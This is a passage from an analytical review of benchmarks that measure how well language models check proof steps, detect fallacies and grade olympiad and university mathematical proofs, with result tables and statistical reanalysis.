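| GLM-5.2 | 55.5 | 92.5 | 69.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50.3 | 93.5 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.7 | 97.9 | 51.3 |

Wang and colleagues report the share of wrong steps caught and the balanced accuracy, from which the share of correct steps accepted can be calculated. With only 200 solutions, the margin of error on balanced F1 is about 3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3 to 7 points for the others. GPT-5.4 is therefore clearly ahead, but the order of the next four models is uncertain.

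The instructions may have lowered some judges' scores. Wang and colleagues asked for a list of specific defects and told the judge to discard vague ones, whereas the original Hard2Verify instructions ask for a verdict on every step. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the original instructions, so the new ones lowered its score only a little. But gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had scored 74.6 in the original study, and its four single runs with the new instructions scored between 65.4 and 69.3. Because the instructions changed, the drop from 83.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 to 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026 doesn't show that Google's judges got worse. The fairest comparison over time is between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which scored 85.8 and 85.3 with the original instructions, so the newer model was no better on this test.

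### Hard2Verify and its first 29 judges

Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent sources, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, two of its shortlists and the Putnam, a North American university competition. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote solutions in numbered steps, without web search or code. Fifty-two annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labeled all 1,860 steps. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63.

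Strong models made these errors by themselves, whereas some earlier test sets contain errors that researchers planted. The problem is open-ended for 78.5% of the solutions, so a judge can't simply compare a final answer with one it remembers. Only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions.

The 29 judges were 23 general language models, which received written instructions, and six process reward models. The table below gives results for eight of them, in per cent. The last two columns give balanced F1 for accepting or rejecting whole solutions and for naming the first wrong step.

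| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Balanced F1, steps | Whole solutions | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| o3 | 95.1 | 62.3 | 75.3 | 82.6 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
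| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The general language models differed almost entirely in how well they caught wrong steps, and the weak ones approved almost every step. All but one of the 23 accepted at least 88% of correct steps, while the share of wrong steps they caught ranged from 10% to 79%.

Many papers report only the two summary measures, but a reader can recover both rates from them. GPT-4.1 has a balanced accuracy of 56.17% and a balanced F1 of 24.66%. By the definitions of these measures, its true positive and true negative rates satisfy

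$$\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} = 2 \times 0.5617 = 1.1234, \qquad \text{TPR} \cdot \text{TNR} = \frac{0.2466 \times 1.1234}{2} \approx 0.1385.$$

Two numbers with that sum and product are the solutions of

$$t^2 - 1.1234\,t + 0.1385 = 0,$$

which are about 0.98 and 0.14. Both formulas treat the rates alike, so the arithmetic cannot show which is which. The remark by Pandit and colleagues that weak judges mark nearly every step correct settles it: GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of correct steps and caught 14% of wrong ones. In counts, it passed 670 of the 780 wrong steps, and 39% of all the steps it accepted were wrong. GPT-5 passed 166 wrong steps, which made up 14% of those it accepted.

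The invalid steps that judges miss often resemble the incomplete arguments in LogicGraph. Pandit and colleagues describe two steps that Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model, approved as a judge but experts marked wrong. One made a general claim about polynomials but proved it only at a single point. The other was a proof by cases that left out a case. These omissions are more serious than a missing citation because nothing elsewhere in the problem fills the gap.

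### The fall from ProcessBench

Some of these judges scored much higher on an older test, ProcessBench. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes it as a set of solutions that various models wrote to problems from four collections, ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Each solution is labeled with its first wrong step or marked as having none. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored a balanced F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench, the best result for a process reward model at the time, but only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench and 2.5 on Hard2Verify.

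Hard2Verify has harder problems than ProcessBench, solutions written by stronger models, and a much larger share of open-ended problems (the share in ProcessBench is about 10%). The last difference probably hurts process reward models most, because many of them learn to predict whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, which is of little use when a problem has no such answer. This model's score also seems to cover only part of Hard2Verify, since its published percentages fit a set with 82 flawed solutions rather than the full 158. Even so, a drop of 41 points is too large for the sample alone to explain, and it shows that a good score on easier, shorter solutions is a poor guide to performance on harder ones.

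### Does more computation help?

Some models have a setting for how much reasoning they write before answering. Pandit and colleagues found that raising it from low to high improved step-level balanced F1 from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120b and from 59.7 to 70.9 for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. GPT-5 also improved, by about 12% of its starting score.

They also used the computation for repetition, running gpt-oss-20b on the low setting up to 16 times per solution and taking a majority vote on each step. This made almost no difference. They argue that checking steps is a sequential task, so one careful reading works better than many rushed ones. The voting rule may matter just as much. If each run misses most of the errors, a majority will usually miss them too, even when one or two runs flag them.

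*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used a different rule with GPT-5.4 mini, counting a step as wrong if any of eight runs flagged it. This caught around 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. It also produces more false alarms, because each extra run can add a flag but not remove one. Repetition can therefore help a judge that misses errors, as long as the rule for combining the runs keeps errors that only a minority of them found.

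The form of the question also affects how well judges do. Pandit and colleagues compared asking directly for the first wrong step with asking for a label on every step and taking the first one labeled "no". Labeling every step raised balanced F1 on the first-error task from 52.5 to 62.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 69.7 to 75.7 for GPT-5, but lowered it from 21.3 to 11.9 for GPT-4.1. A plausible reason is that labeling makes the model check each step more closely, which helps only if the model can recognize an error.

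### Is checking easier than solving?

To test whether judging a proof takes less ability than writing one, Pandit and colleagues had the three models that wrote the solutions judge their own work. On all but a few problems, the share of steps on which a model's verdicts agreed with the experts was higher than the share it had got right when writing the solution. They conclude that a judge may not need to be as strong as the model it checks.

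That comparison sets a low bar. A judge that accepts every step agrees with the experts on exactly the correct steps, so its rate of agreement equals the share of steps that are correct. A judge exceeds that share if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones, so Claude Sonnet 4 could exceed it while missing most errors.

In the same study, the ranking of the judges roughly follows how well the models solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that judging may require a certain level of solving ability. The share of errors caught also depended on which model wrote the solution. All three models caught the largest share in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share in Gemini's. A judge is therefore most likely to fail on solutions from strong models, which people most need help checking.

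### How errors on steps add up

A judge that passes a proof only if it accepts every step has many chances to reject a correct one. If it accepts each correct step with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it passes a correct proof of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. For a judge that accepts 95% of correct steps and a proof of 20 steps,

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36,$$

so it passes the proof only 36% of the time. To pass 90% of such proofs, it would have to accept about 99.5% of correct steps.

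Real judges' errors are not independent across steps, so they pass more fully correct solutions than they would if each step carried a separate chance of error. In Hard2Verify, where solutions average 9.3 steps, GPT-5 accepted 94.35% of correct steps. If its errors were independent, it would have passed about 58% of the fully correct solutions, but it passed 86% (36 of 42). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same calculation gives 31%, but it passed 81%.

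False alarms probably cluster for two reasons. The grading rules count any step that relies on a wrong step as wrong, so a judge that wrongly rejects one step will often reject the steps that follow. Solutions also differ in difficulty, and a judge confused by one part of an argument is likely to be confused by the next. The calculation somewhat overstates the clustering if correct solutions are shorter than average, or if most false alarms fall on the correct steps of flawed solutions.

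Missed errors also cluster, and here clustering is harmful because it lets more flawed solutions through. The 158 flawed solutions average almost five wrong steps each, and a judge needs to flag only one to reject the solution. If GPT-4.1's 14% chance of catching a wrong step had been independent from step to step, it would have rejected about half of the flawed solutions, but it rejected only 20%. A judge that misses the original mistake is likely to accept the steps that build on it.

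A judge can also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. When GPT-5 labeled every step, it rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the first step it marked wrong was the experts' first error in only 107 of those. The first count matters for filtering out bad proofs, and the second for repairing a proof or training a model on the judge's feedback.

### Long traces and research papers

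The solutions in Hard2Verify are finished proofs. The reasoning that a model writes while it works on a problem, called a trace, is longer and includes false starts and changes of plan. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 traces from three reasoning models. The problems cover mathematics, programming, natural science and general reasoning. An average trace has about 4,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 16 sections. People with master's or doctoral degrees marked the sections that contain errors.

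GPT-4-turbo was the best of the original judges. It found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Its F1 score was 40.8, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 27.0. These are ordinary F1 scores for finding errors, calculated for each trace and then averaged, so they aren't comparable with balanced F1.

Wang and colleagues report balanced F1 scores on DeltaBench of 61.8 for GPT-5.4 and 58.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, well below the same models' scores on Hard2Verify. In their test with the original measure, Opus 4.6 scored 43.4, less than three points above GPT-4-turbo. The instructions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of the large gains that models made elsewhere in that time. Unclear labels may partly explain these results. If a model tries an idea that fails and then drops it, people can reasonably disagree about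 whether that section contains an error.

Length is another likely cause. He and colleagues found that general language models scored markedly lower on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000. The scores of process reward models, which judged one section at a time, varied less with length but were worse overall. Judges were generally best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting a bad strategy. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. A judge can spot a wrong sum by checking one line, but it has to consider the whole problem to see that a strategy cannot work.

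Research mathematics papers are both long and difficult. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a specific lemma or theorem. The papers contained 109 known errors, and eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, even combined, missed about 40% of them. The model also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some of these may have been real mistakes that the papers' authors never disclosed.

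They then tested a stronger model, GPT-5.5, on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems. Mathematicians acting as referees had found 24 errors in these proofs. The judge could search the web and was told to look for counterexamples and check every citation. In one run, it found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections matched an error the referees had found. Further runs found almost no additional errors, so the judge kept missing mostly the same ones. Sixteen proofs is a small sample, and Barkallah and colleagues kept only those on which the referees' overall ratings agreed, which may have left out the most debatable cases.

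### Fallacies in ordinary language

Most arguments that people want checked are not mathematical. In *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a test called SmartyPat-Bench from joke questions on a Reddit forum for bad science. One example is "Why do meteors always land in craters?", which mistakes an effect for a cause. Two of the researchers labeled 502 such posts with one or more of 14 types of fallacy. The team added 502 sound sentences of similar length from general web text and asked nine models, all from 2024 or early 2025, whether each text contained a fallacy.

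The models missed almost none of the fallacies but raised many false alarms. Their F1 scores for detection ran from 0.845 (Llama 3.1) to 0.934 (DeepSeek V3). With equal numbers of fallacious and sound texts, and no fallacies missed, the share of sound texts that a model wrongly flags is

$$2\left(\frac{1}{F_1} - 1\right),$$

which gives about 14% for DeepSeek V3 and 37% for Llama 3.1. The true figures are slightly lower if a model missed a few fallacies. Claude 3.7, for instance, objected to the advice that a beginner should start with a flat board, because the rule was too general.

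This is the opposite of GPT-4.1's behavior on Hard2Verify, and the test materials explain much of the difference. Finding a gap in an olympiad proof takes mathematical skill, while the absurdity of a joke question is obvious. A model could also separate jokes from ordinary web text by tone, without following the logic, so the near-absence of misses is weak evidence that these judges would catch a subtle fallacy in a serious argument. Xu and colleagues suggest that the false alarms occur because a model that has to look for fallacies assumes there must be one.

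They also conclude that reasoning models detect fallacies less well because they overanalyze, but their results only partly support this. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, scored well below DeepSeek V3 (about 0.85 against 0.93), and extended thinking lowered Claude 3.7's score by one point. But o3-mini, OpenAI's reasoning model, beat the non-reasoning GPT-4o.

The models were much worse at naming the fallacy than at noticing that something was wrong. Their labels included the human one for 37% to 52% of the posts, averaged over 11 of the fallacy types with equal weight. They did well on false causes and false analogies and worst on quotations taken out of context, such as the question of whether an apple a day will prevent someone from getting a PhD. Six of the types have seven examples or fewer, so some of these averages are based on very few posts.

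A model can include the right label just by listing many, so Xu and colleagues used a second score that penalizes wrong guesses. The label in position $i$ of a model's list earns $1/i$ if it is correct and loses $1/i$ if it isn't. Every model's total over all the posts was negative, ranging from −8 for o3-mini to −305 for Llama 3.1. The boundaries between fallacy types are partly conventional, so some of the labels counted as wrong may be defensible.

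SmartyPat-Bench provides little evidence about how often judges notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. About 35% of its labels are for a false premise and 30% for a word used in two senses. Only nine labels are for the two classic errors of form, reasoning from "if A then B" to "if B then A" or to "if not A then not B". Measuring how often judges miss those errors in everyday prose would require serious arguments with the same subjects and tone that differ only in whether the conclusion follows.

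## How well do language models grade whole mathematical proofs?

Proofs are hard to grade automatically because there is usually no final answer to check. The problem often states the conclusion ("Prove that ..."), so the marks depend on the reasoning that leads to it. Even when a problem does have an answer, finding it can be the easy part. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for every strictly increasing function $g$ that takes every real value and satisfies $g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x$. OpenAI's o3 tried functions of the form $ax + b$, found $g(x) = 5x$, and declared it the only solution. The answer is right, but o3 had ruled out only other functions of that form, so a competition would give it little or no credit.

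One gap in a proof can make the rest almost worthless, while another might lose only a single mark. A grader has to find the gap and then decide how much of the argument depends on it. Mathematics olympiads mark each solution from 0 to 7 against a marking scheme. According to Luong and colleagues, most solutions get 5 to 7 or 0 to 2, and human markers are usually consistent.

### Proofs with planted errors

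Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested judges on proofs with planted errors. They rewrote correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) so that each version should lose particular points in the marking scheme. An error in a fundamental step lost more points, because later points depended on that step. The resulting test, Trojan-Bench(H), has 48 solutions with grades from two experts. Of the 71 planted errors, 27 are logical gaps, 18 are misapplied theorems, 12 are conceptual errors such as misreading the problem, 8 are calculation mistakes, and 6 are justifications that are correct but incomplete.

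The two experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one mark of each other on 85%. Ospanov and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.76 between them, which looks low for marks that close. With squared weights, the formula for kappa can be rewritten as

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + b^2},$$

where RMSE is the root-mean-square difference between the two markers (1.09 here), $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of their marks, and $b$ is the difference between their average marks. The judges' published results imply that the official marks have a standard deviation of about 2.3. If both experts' marks were that spread out, kappa would be $1 - 1.09^2/(2 \times 2.3^2) \approx 0.89$, which is also the correlation that Ospanov and colleagues report between the experts. They may have calculated kappa problem by problem and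 averaged the results, which would lower it. Either way, 0.76 is probably a modest estimate of how well the experts agreed.

Each judge graded the proofs under two conditions, one with a reference solution and the marking scheme and one with only the problem and the proof. The table gives results for eleven of the judges, with each proof's grade averaged over 16 gradings. The average error is in marks, and a positive figure means the judge was too generous.

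| Judge | Kappa, with references | Average error | Kappa, without | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | +0.44 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.65 | +0.23 | 0.52 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | +0.98 | 0.48 | −0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking | 0.55 | +1.17 | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.49 | +1.33 | 0.39 | +1.56 |
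| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | +1.50 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | +1.83 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.31 | +1.92 | 0.43 | −0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no thinking | 0.29 | +2.08 | 0.06 | −2.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.81 |

No judge reached 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education, even with the references, and the best result without them was 0.53. With only 48 pairs of marks, an ordinary correlation of 0.69 would have a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.8, so the order of the leading judges is uncertain. The best judge could be as good as the experts if their kappa really is 0.76, but this is much less likely if it is closer to 0.89.

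When given the references, every judge in the table except DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded too generously, and GPT-4o gave nearly full marks to everything. Without the references, most of the same judges graded the same proofs too harshly. DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking shifted by almost five marks between the two conditions. A judge's leniency therefore depends on the material it is given as well as on the model.

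Three of these judges (GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi K2.5) also did better without the references. Ospanov and colleagues found that the smaller ones often failed to follow the reference solution, made things up, and tended to award most of the points on each line of the marking scheme. The design of the test probably adds to the problem. Each flawed proof began as a correct solution, so it resembles the reference almost line by line and can mislead a judge that looks for resemblance. Proofs that a model or a student writes from scratch are less likely to mislead a judge in this way.

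### What reference solutions and marking schemes change

Language models grade model-written proofs much better when they have a marking scheme. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, covering 145 problems from six competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the known solutions. Five experts then graded the proofs with these schemes, but could also credit valid approaches that a scheme did not cover. When more than one expert graded a proof, their grades were within one mark of each other 87.5% of the time.

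Ma and colleagues gave six judges different combinations of the reference solution and the marking scheme. The table shows the average size of their errors in marks, with the average signed error in brackets.

| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
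| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

The marking scheme alone cut o3's errors by more than a third and DeepSeek-R1's by more than half. A reference solution alone reduced errors much less. Ma and colleagues recommend giving both, but their figures support that only for o3. Adding the reference solution to the scheme raised the average mark from each of the six judges by 0.3 to 0.8. This made o3, which had been the strictest, more accurate, but it made the other five less accurate, some only slightly. The Trojan-Bench results fit this pattern, since those judges had both documents and were mostly too generous.

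Without either document, o3's marks bunched towards the middle of the scale. It gave an average of 1.7 extra marks to proofs that the experts had marked 0 to 2, and gave good proofs (5 to 7) about 0.8 marks less than it did with the documents. Ma and colleagues suggest that a judge with no reference cannot tell how much of the solution an incomplete proof contains.

Some of the benefit comes from the judge using the same grading schemes as the experts. When Ma and colleagues replaced these schemes with newly generated ones, from the same model or a different one, o3's marks moved further from the experts'. A scheme can bring a judge's marks closer to the experts' by setting how much each step is worth, without helping the judge find more errors.

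But a shared scheme can't be the whole explanation. In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write its own scheme, which the human graders had not used. Their procedure groups known solutions by approach and picks the group closest to the proof being graded. The model then breaks a solution from that group into its main ideas, divides the seven points among them, and grades the proof. The researchers tested the procedure on solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and USAMO, which judges from the MathArena project had marked, and on 90 solutions to problems shortlisted for earlier IMOs.

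| What the judge had | Kappa, MathArena | Kappa, IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Plus a similar reference solution | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Plus its own marking scheme | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| The same, with points for milestones | 0.73 | 0.71 |

A "milestone" is an intermediate result that the proof must establish, by any route. Again, the marking scheme made more difference than the reference solution. Mahdavi and colleagues also had the simplest judge grade each shortlist proof several times and averaged the marks. This brought no consistent improvement, so the extra computation does not account for the gain.

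Changing the general grading rules has much less effect than supplying a list of points. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 Pro grade university-level proofs under two sets of criteria. The first lets the writer rely on anything an expert would take for granted. The second, modeled on an undergraduate course, deducts marks for advanced theorems used without derivation. The judge's marks had a correlation of 0.69 with the human marks under the first set and 0.67 under the second. The human graders had used only the first set, so the correlation should have fallen more if the judge had enforced the stricter rule. The drop could also be small because few proofs used such theorems, but Gonzalez and colleagues describe the habit as pervasive.

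### Good averages and wrong marks

The most favorable evidence for automatic proof grading comes from Google DeepMind. Luong and colleagues built ProofAutoGrader, which gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the proof, a reference solution and specific guidelines, and asks it for a mark of 7, 6, 1 or 0. They compared its marks with those of experts on 840 proofs, 60 from each of 14 models. The correlation between the models' average marks from ProofAutoGrader and from the experts was 0.96 on 30 basic problems and 0.93 on 30 advanced ones. For 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

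Those correlations compare one average per model, and averages can agree while the individual marks do not. In this invented example, three models write four proofs each:

| Model | Experts' marks | Judge's marks | Average from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 6, 0 | 7, 0, 6, 7 | 5 |
| B | 7, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 7, 0, 1 | 2 |
| C | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The averages match exactly, so their correlation is 1. But the judge marked only 4 of the 12 proofs correctly, and the correlation between the individual marks is 0.13. It failed two perfect proofs and gave full marks to two worthless ones.

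Real errors don't cancel so neatly, but they do shrink when one averages them. The 14 models' average marks on the advanced problems have a standard deviation of about 1.16. Suppose the judge's error on each proof varies with a standard deviation of 2.5 marks, independently from proof to proof. Over 30 problems, the error in a model's average then has a standard deviation of $2.5/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.46$, and the expected correlation is

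$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{1.16^2 + 0.46^2}} \approx 0.93.$$

So even a judge that was often off by two or three marks would be expected to produce the published correlation. The correlation also depends heavily on one system, a version of Gemini Deep Think, which supplies more than half of the variance. It earned 66% of the marks on the advanced problems, while no other model in the comparison got above 38%.

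ProofAutoGrader's actual errors are probably much milder than those in the invented example, where the judge confuses 0 with 7. When Luong and colleagues cross-tabulated the 840 pairs of marks, the most common confusion was between "incorrect" and "partial", which are worth 0 and 1 on the judge's scale. Confusing these two grades on one proof changes a 30-problem average by only a thirtieth of a mark, and neither grade would lead anyone to accept the proof.

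A second test by Luong and colleagues, IMO-GradingBench, measures how well models grade individual proofs. It has 1,000 proofs, split roughly evenly among four grades (correct, almost, partial and incorrect), and the judge gets no reference solution or guidelines. The best judge, o3, chose the right grade for 54% of the proofs and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 44%, while guessing would give about 25%. Luong and colleagues attribute the difference from ProofAutoGrader's results both to the missing references and to the lack of averaging across proofs. They recommend human checking alongside ProofAutoGrader when the grade of an individual proof matters.

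The same cancellation appears in the results of Gonzalez and colleagues. They collected 272 problems from ten university subjects and had five models write proofs. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours in total grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more counts as a pass. Seven judges then graded the same proofs. These are the results for three of the judges, in per cent. The balanced F1 scores, and the rates at which GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick failed sound proofs, were calculated from the published rates.

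| Judge | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1 | 38.0 | 8.7 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2 | 39.6 | 12.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2 | 74.8 | 2.5 | 40.1 |

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, and DeepSeek-V3's pass rate came closest to theirs. But at these rates, it would misgrade 211 of every 1,000 proofs, passing 128 flawed ones and failing 83 sound ones. The two kinds of error mostly offset each other in the pass rate, so it would pass only 45 more proofs than the experts.

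### Which proofs deceive a judge

GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the flawed proofs in that study, while GPT-5 accepted only about 6% of the flawed solutions in Hard2Verify when it checked them step by step. Mahdavi and colleagues also found that a judge given only the problem and the proof can separate complete solutions from incomplete ones quite well, but it gives weak solutions far too much credit and almost never awards less than 3 marks.

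The mix of proofs probably explains much of the difference. The MathArena solutions are mostly either complete or nearly worthless, and the flawed solutions in Hard2Verify contain almost five wrong steps each, which gives a judge several chances to catch an error. In some university subjects, many failed proofs have a sound structure but a few subtle, fatal gaps, such as confusing two kinds of convergence. An accept-or-reject judge can therefore look reliable on a test with few nearly correct proofs and still fail on one with many.

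Two cases from Luong and colleagues show what errors in each direction look like. The first problem gives positive numbers $x, y, z, t$ with $2(x+y+z+t) \ge xyzt$ and asks for a proof that $x^2+y^2+z^2+t^2 \ge xyzt$. The solution quotes a standard inequality, $x+y+z+t \ge 4\sqrt[4]{xyzt}$, "substitutes" it into the given condition, and obtains

$$8\sqrt[4]{xyzt} \ge xyzt.$$

That does not follow. Both facts give lower bounds on the same sum, and either lower bound could be the larger one. With the numbers 10, 2, 1 and 1, the given condition holds ($28 \ge 20$), but the left side of the new inequality is about 16.9 and the right side is 20. The expert gave the solution 0 marks, but ProofAutoGrader checked this step and accepted it. The step looks like ordinary algebra, and a reader who doesn't check the direction of the inequality will miss the error.

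The second is a geometry problem with an unexpected solution. The solution rests on a lemma that is false as written because it omits one condition. With that condition restored, the lemma is easy to prove and everything else works, so the expert gave the solution 6 out of 7. ProofAutoGrader correctly identified the lemma as false but overestimated how much that mattered, calling the argument fundamentally flawed and giving it 0.

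Ma and colleagues found the same difficulty judging how serious errors are in their own best judge, ProofGrader, which takes the median of five gradings by o3 with the reference solution and the marking scheme. Its average error was 0.93 marks, and 78% of its marks were within one mark of the experts'. They read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five gradings were off by two or more marks, and report over-crediting and under-crediting at similar rates (10.8% and 12.2%). The judge gave too many marks when a solution followed the layout of the marking scheme or used advanced techniques around a false central claim. It also treated fatal errors, such as a failed reduction to a simpler case, as small gaps in the justification. It gave too few marks when it penalized an early misstep in an otherwise correct proof, counted one flaw twice, or took marks off for leaving tiny steps unjustified.

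These errors matter less when choosing among proofs, because a judge only has to rank a good proof first, and marks that are all slightly too high or too low don't change the ranking. In a separate test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and each judge picked the one it rated highest. Experts gave ProofGrader's picks an average of 4.14 marks, compared with 2.48 for the picks of a judge that could only label proofs "correct" or "incorrect". The best available proof for each problem averaged 4.62.

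Leniency also varies by subject. Gonzalez and colleagues found that in combinatorics, the judges Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max marked proofs 0.36 and 0.30 too high, respectively, on the 0-to-1 scale. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept standard calculations with routine steps left out, while the judges deduct marks for the missing steps. Combinatorial proofs more often depend on constructing a new object, and a judge may reward an argument that only appears to construct one.

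A judge has to catch the kinds of shortcuts that models take in their own proofs. In an algorithms problem about arbitrary graphs, models assumed that the graph was finite so that an induction would end. In a graph theory problem, they assumed that a required one-to-one correspondence existed and never checked that the graph was connected. The human graders deducted heavily for such shortcuts, but Gonzalez and colleagues report that the model judges often gave partial credit for persuasive structure. They also found that Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, though the correlations (about 0.16) are too weak to explain much of these two models' leniency.

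Near-complete proofs are hard for people to grade too. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), human experts and a language model graded proofs for 11 graduate problems in graph theory. The model and the experts disagreed systematically, most of all on wordy or almost complete proofs. The experts also sometimes disagreed with one another, with kappa between pairs of graders ranging from 0.48 to 0.83. Eleven problems are too few to say how often a model misgrades a proof, but the wide range in kappa suggests that a human mark may be one of several reasonable opinions.

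People agree more when they only have to accept or reject a proof. Ospanov and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 90.4% from the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of model-written proofs with binary verdicts from human judges. GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts on about 82% of the university-level proofs and DeepSeek-V3 on about 79%, calculated from the rates in the table above. The proofs are different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that disagreement among experts is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

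### Training on planted errors

Human experts need a lot of time to write convincing flawed proofs, so Ospanov and colleagues automated the job. Their method, TROJAN, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a correct solution, its marking scheme and a target mark for each part. The model adds errors to match those marks, criticizes the result, and revises it until it approves two versions in a row or runs out of rounds. This produced 200 proofs for problems from four competitions. Experts graded a sample of 50, and about 83% of the target marks were within one point of the experts' marks.

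They then trained two open models on these proofs, with the following results.

| Judge | Kappa before | Kappa after | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with references | 0.02 | 0.35 | +3.23 | +0.27 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with references | 0.36 | 0.47 | +1.54 | +0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without | 0.06 | 0.07 | +0.63 | +0.39 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, without | −0.11 | 0.06 | −3.40 | +0.21 |

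When the smaller model had a marking scheme, training removed most of its tendency to give marks that were too high. Without a scheme, both models' average error fell because their marks moved closer to the right overall level, but they stayed close to chance at distinguishing better proofs from worse ones. The training set included flawed solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with those problems. Both models answered without a reasoning phase, which probably made their grading less accurate before and after training.

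### Making the judge argue for every mark

Ospanov and colleagues' other remedy, MABGrader, needs no training. The judge writes an argument for each of the eight possible marks, from 0 to 7. It then reads one argument at a time and rates how fair that mark is from 1 to 5, and the program converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1. The judge can give only 16 ratings, so the program selects which marks are rated again.

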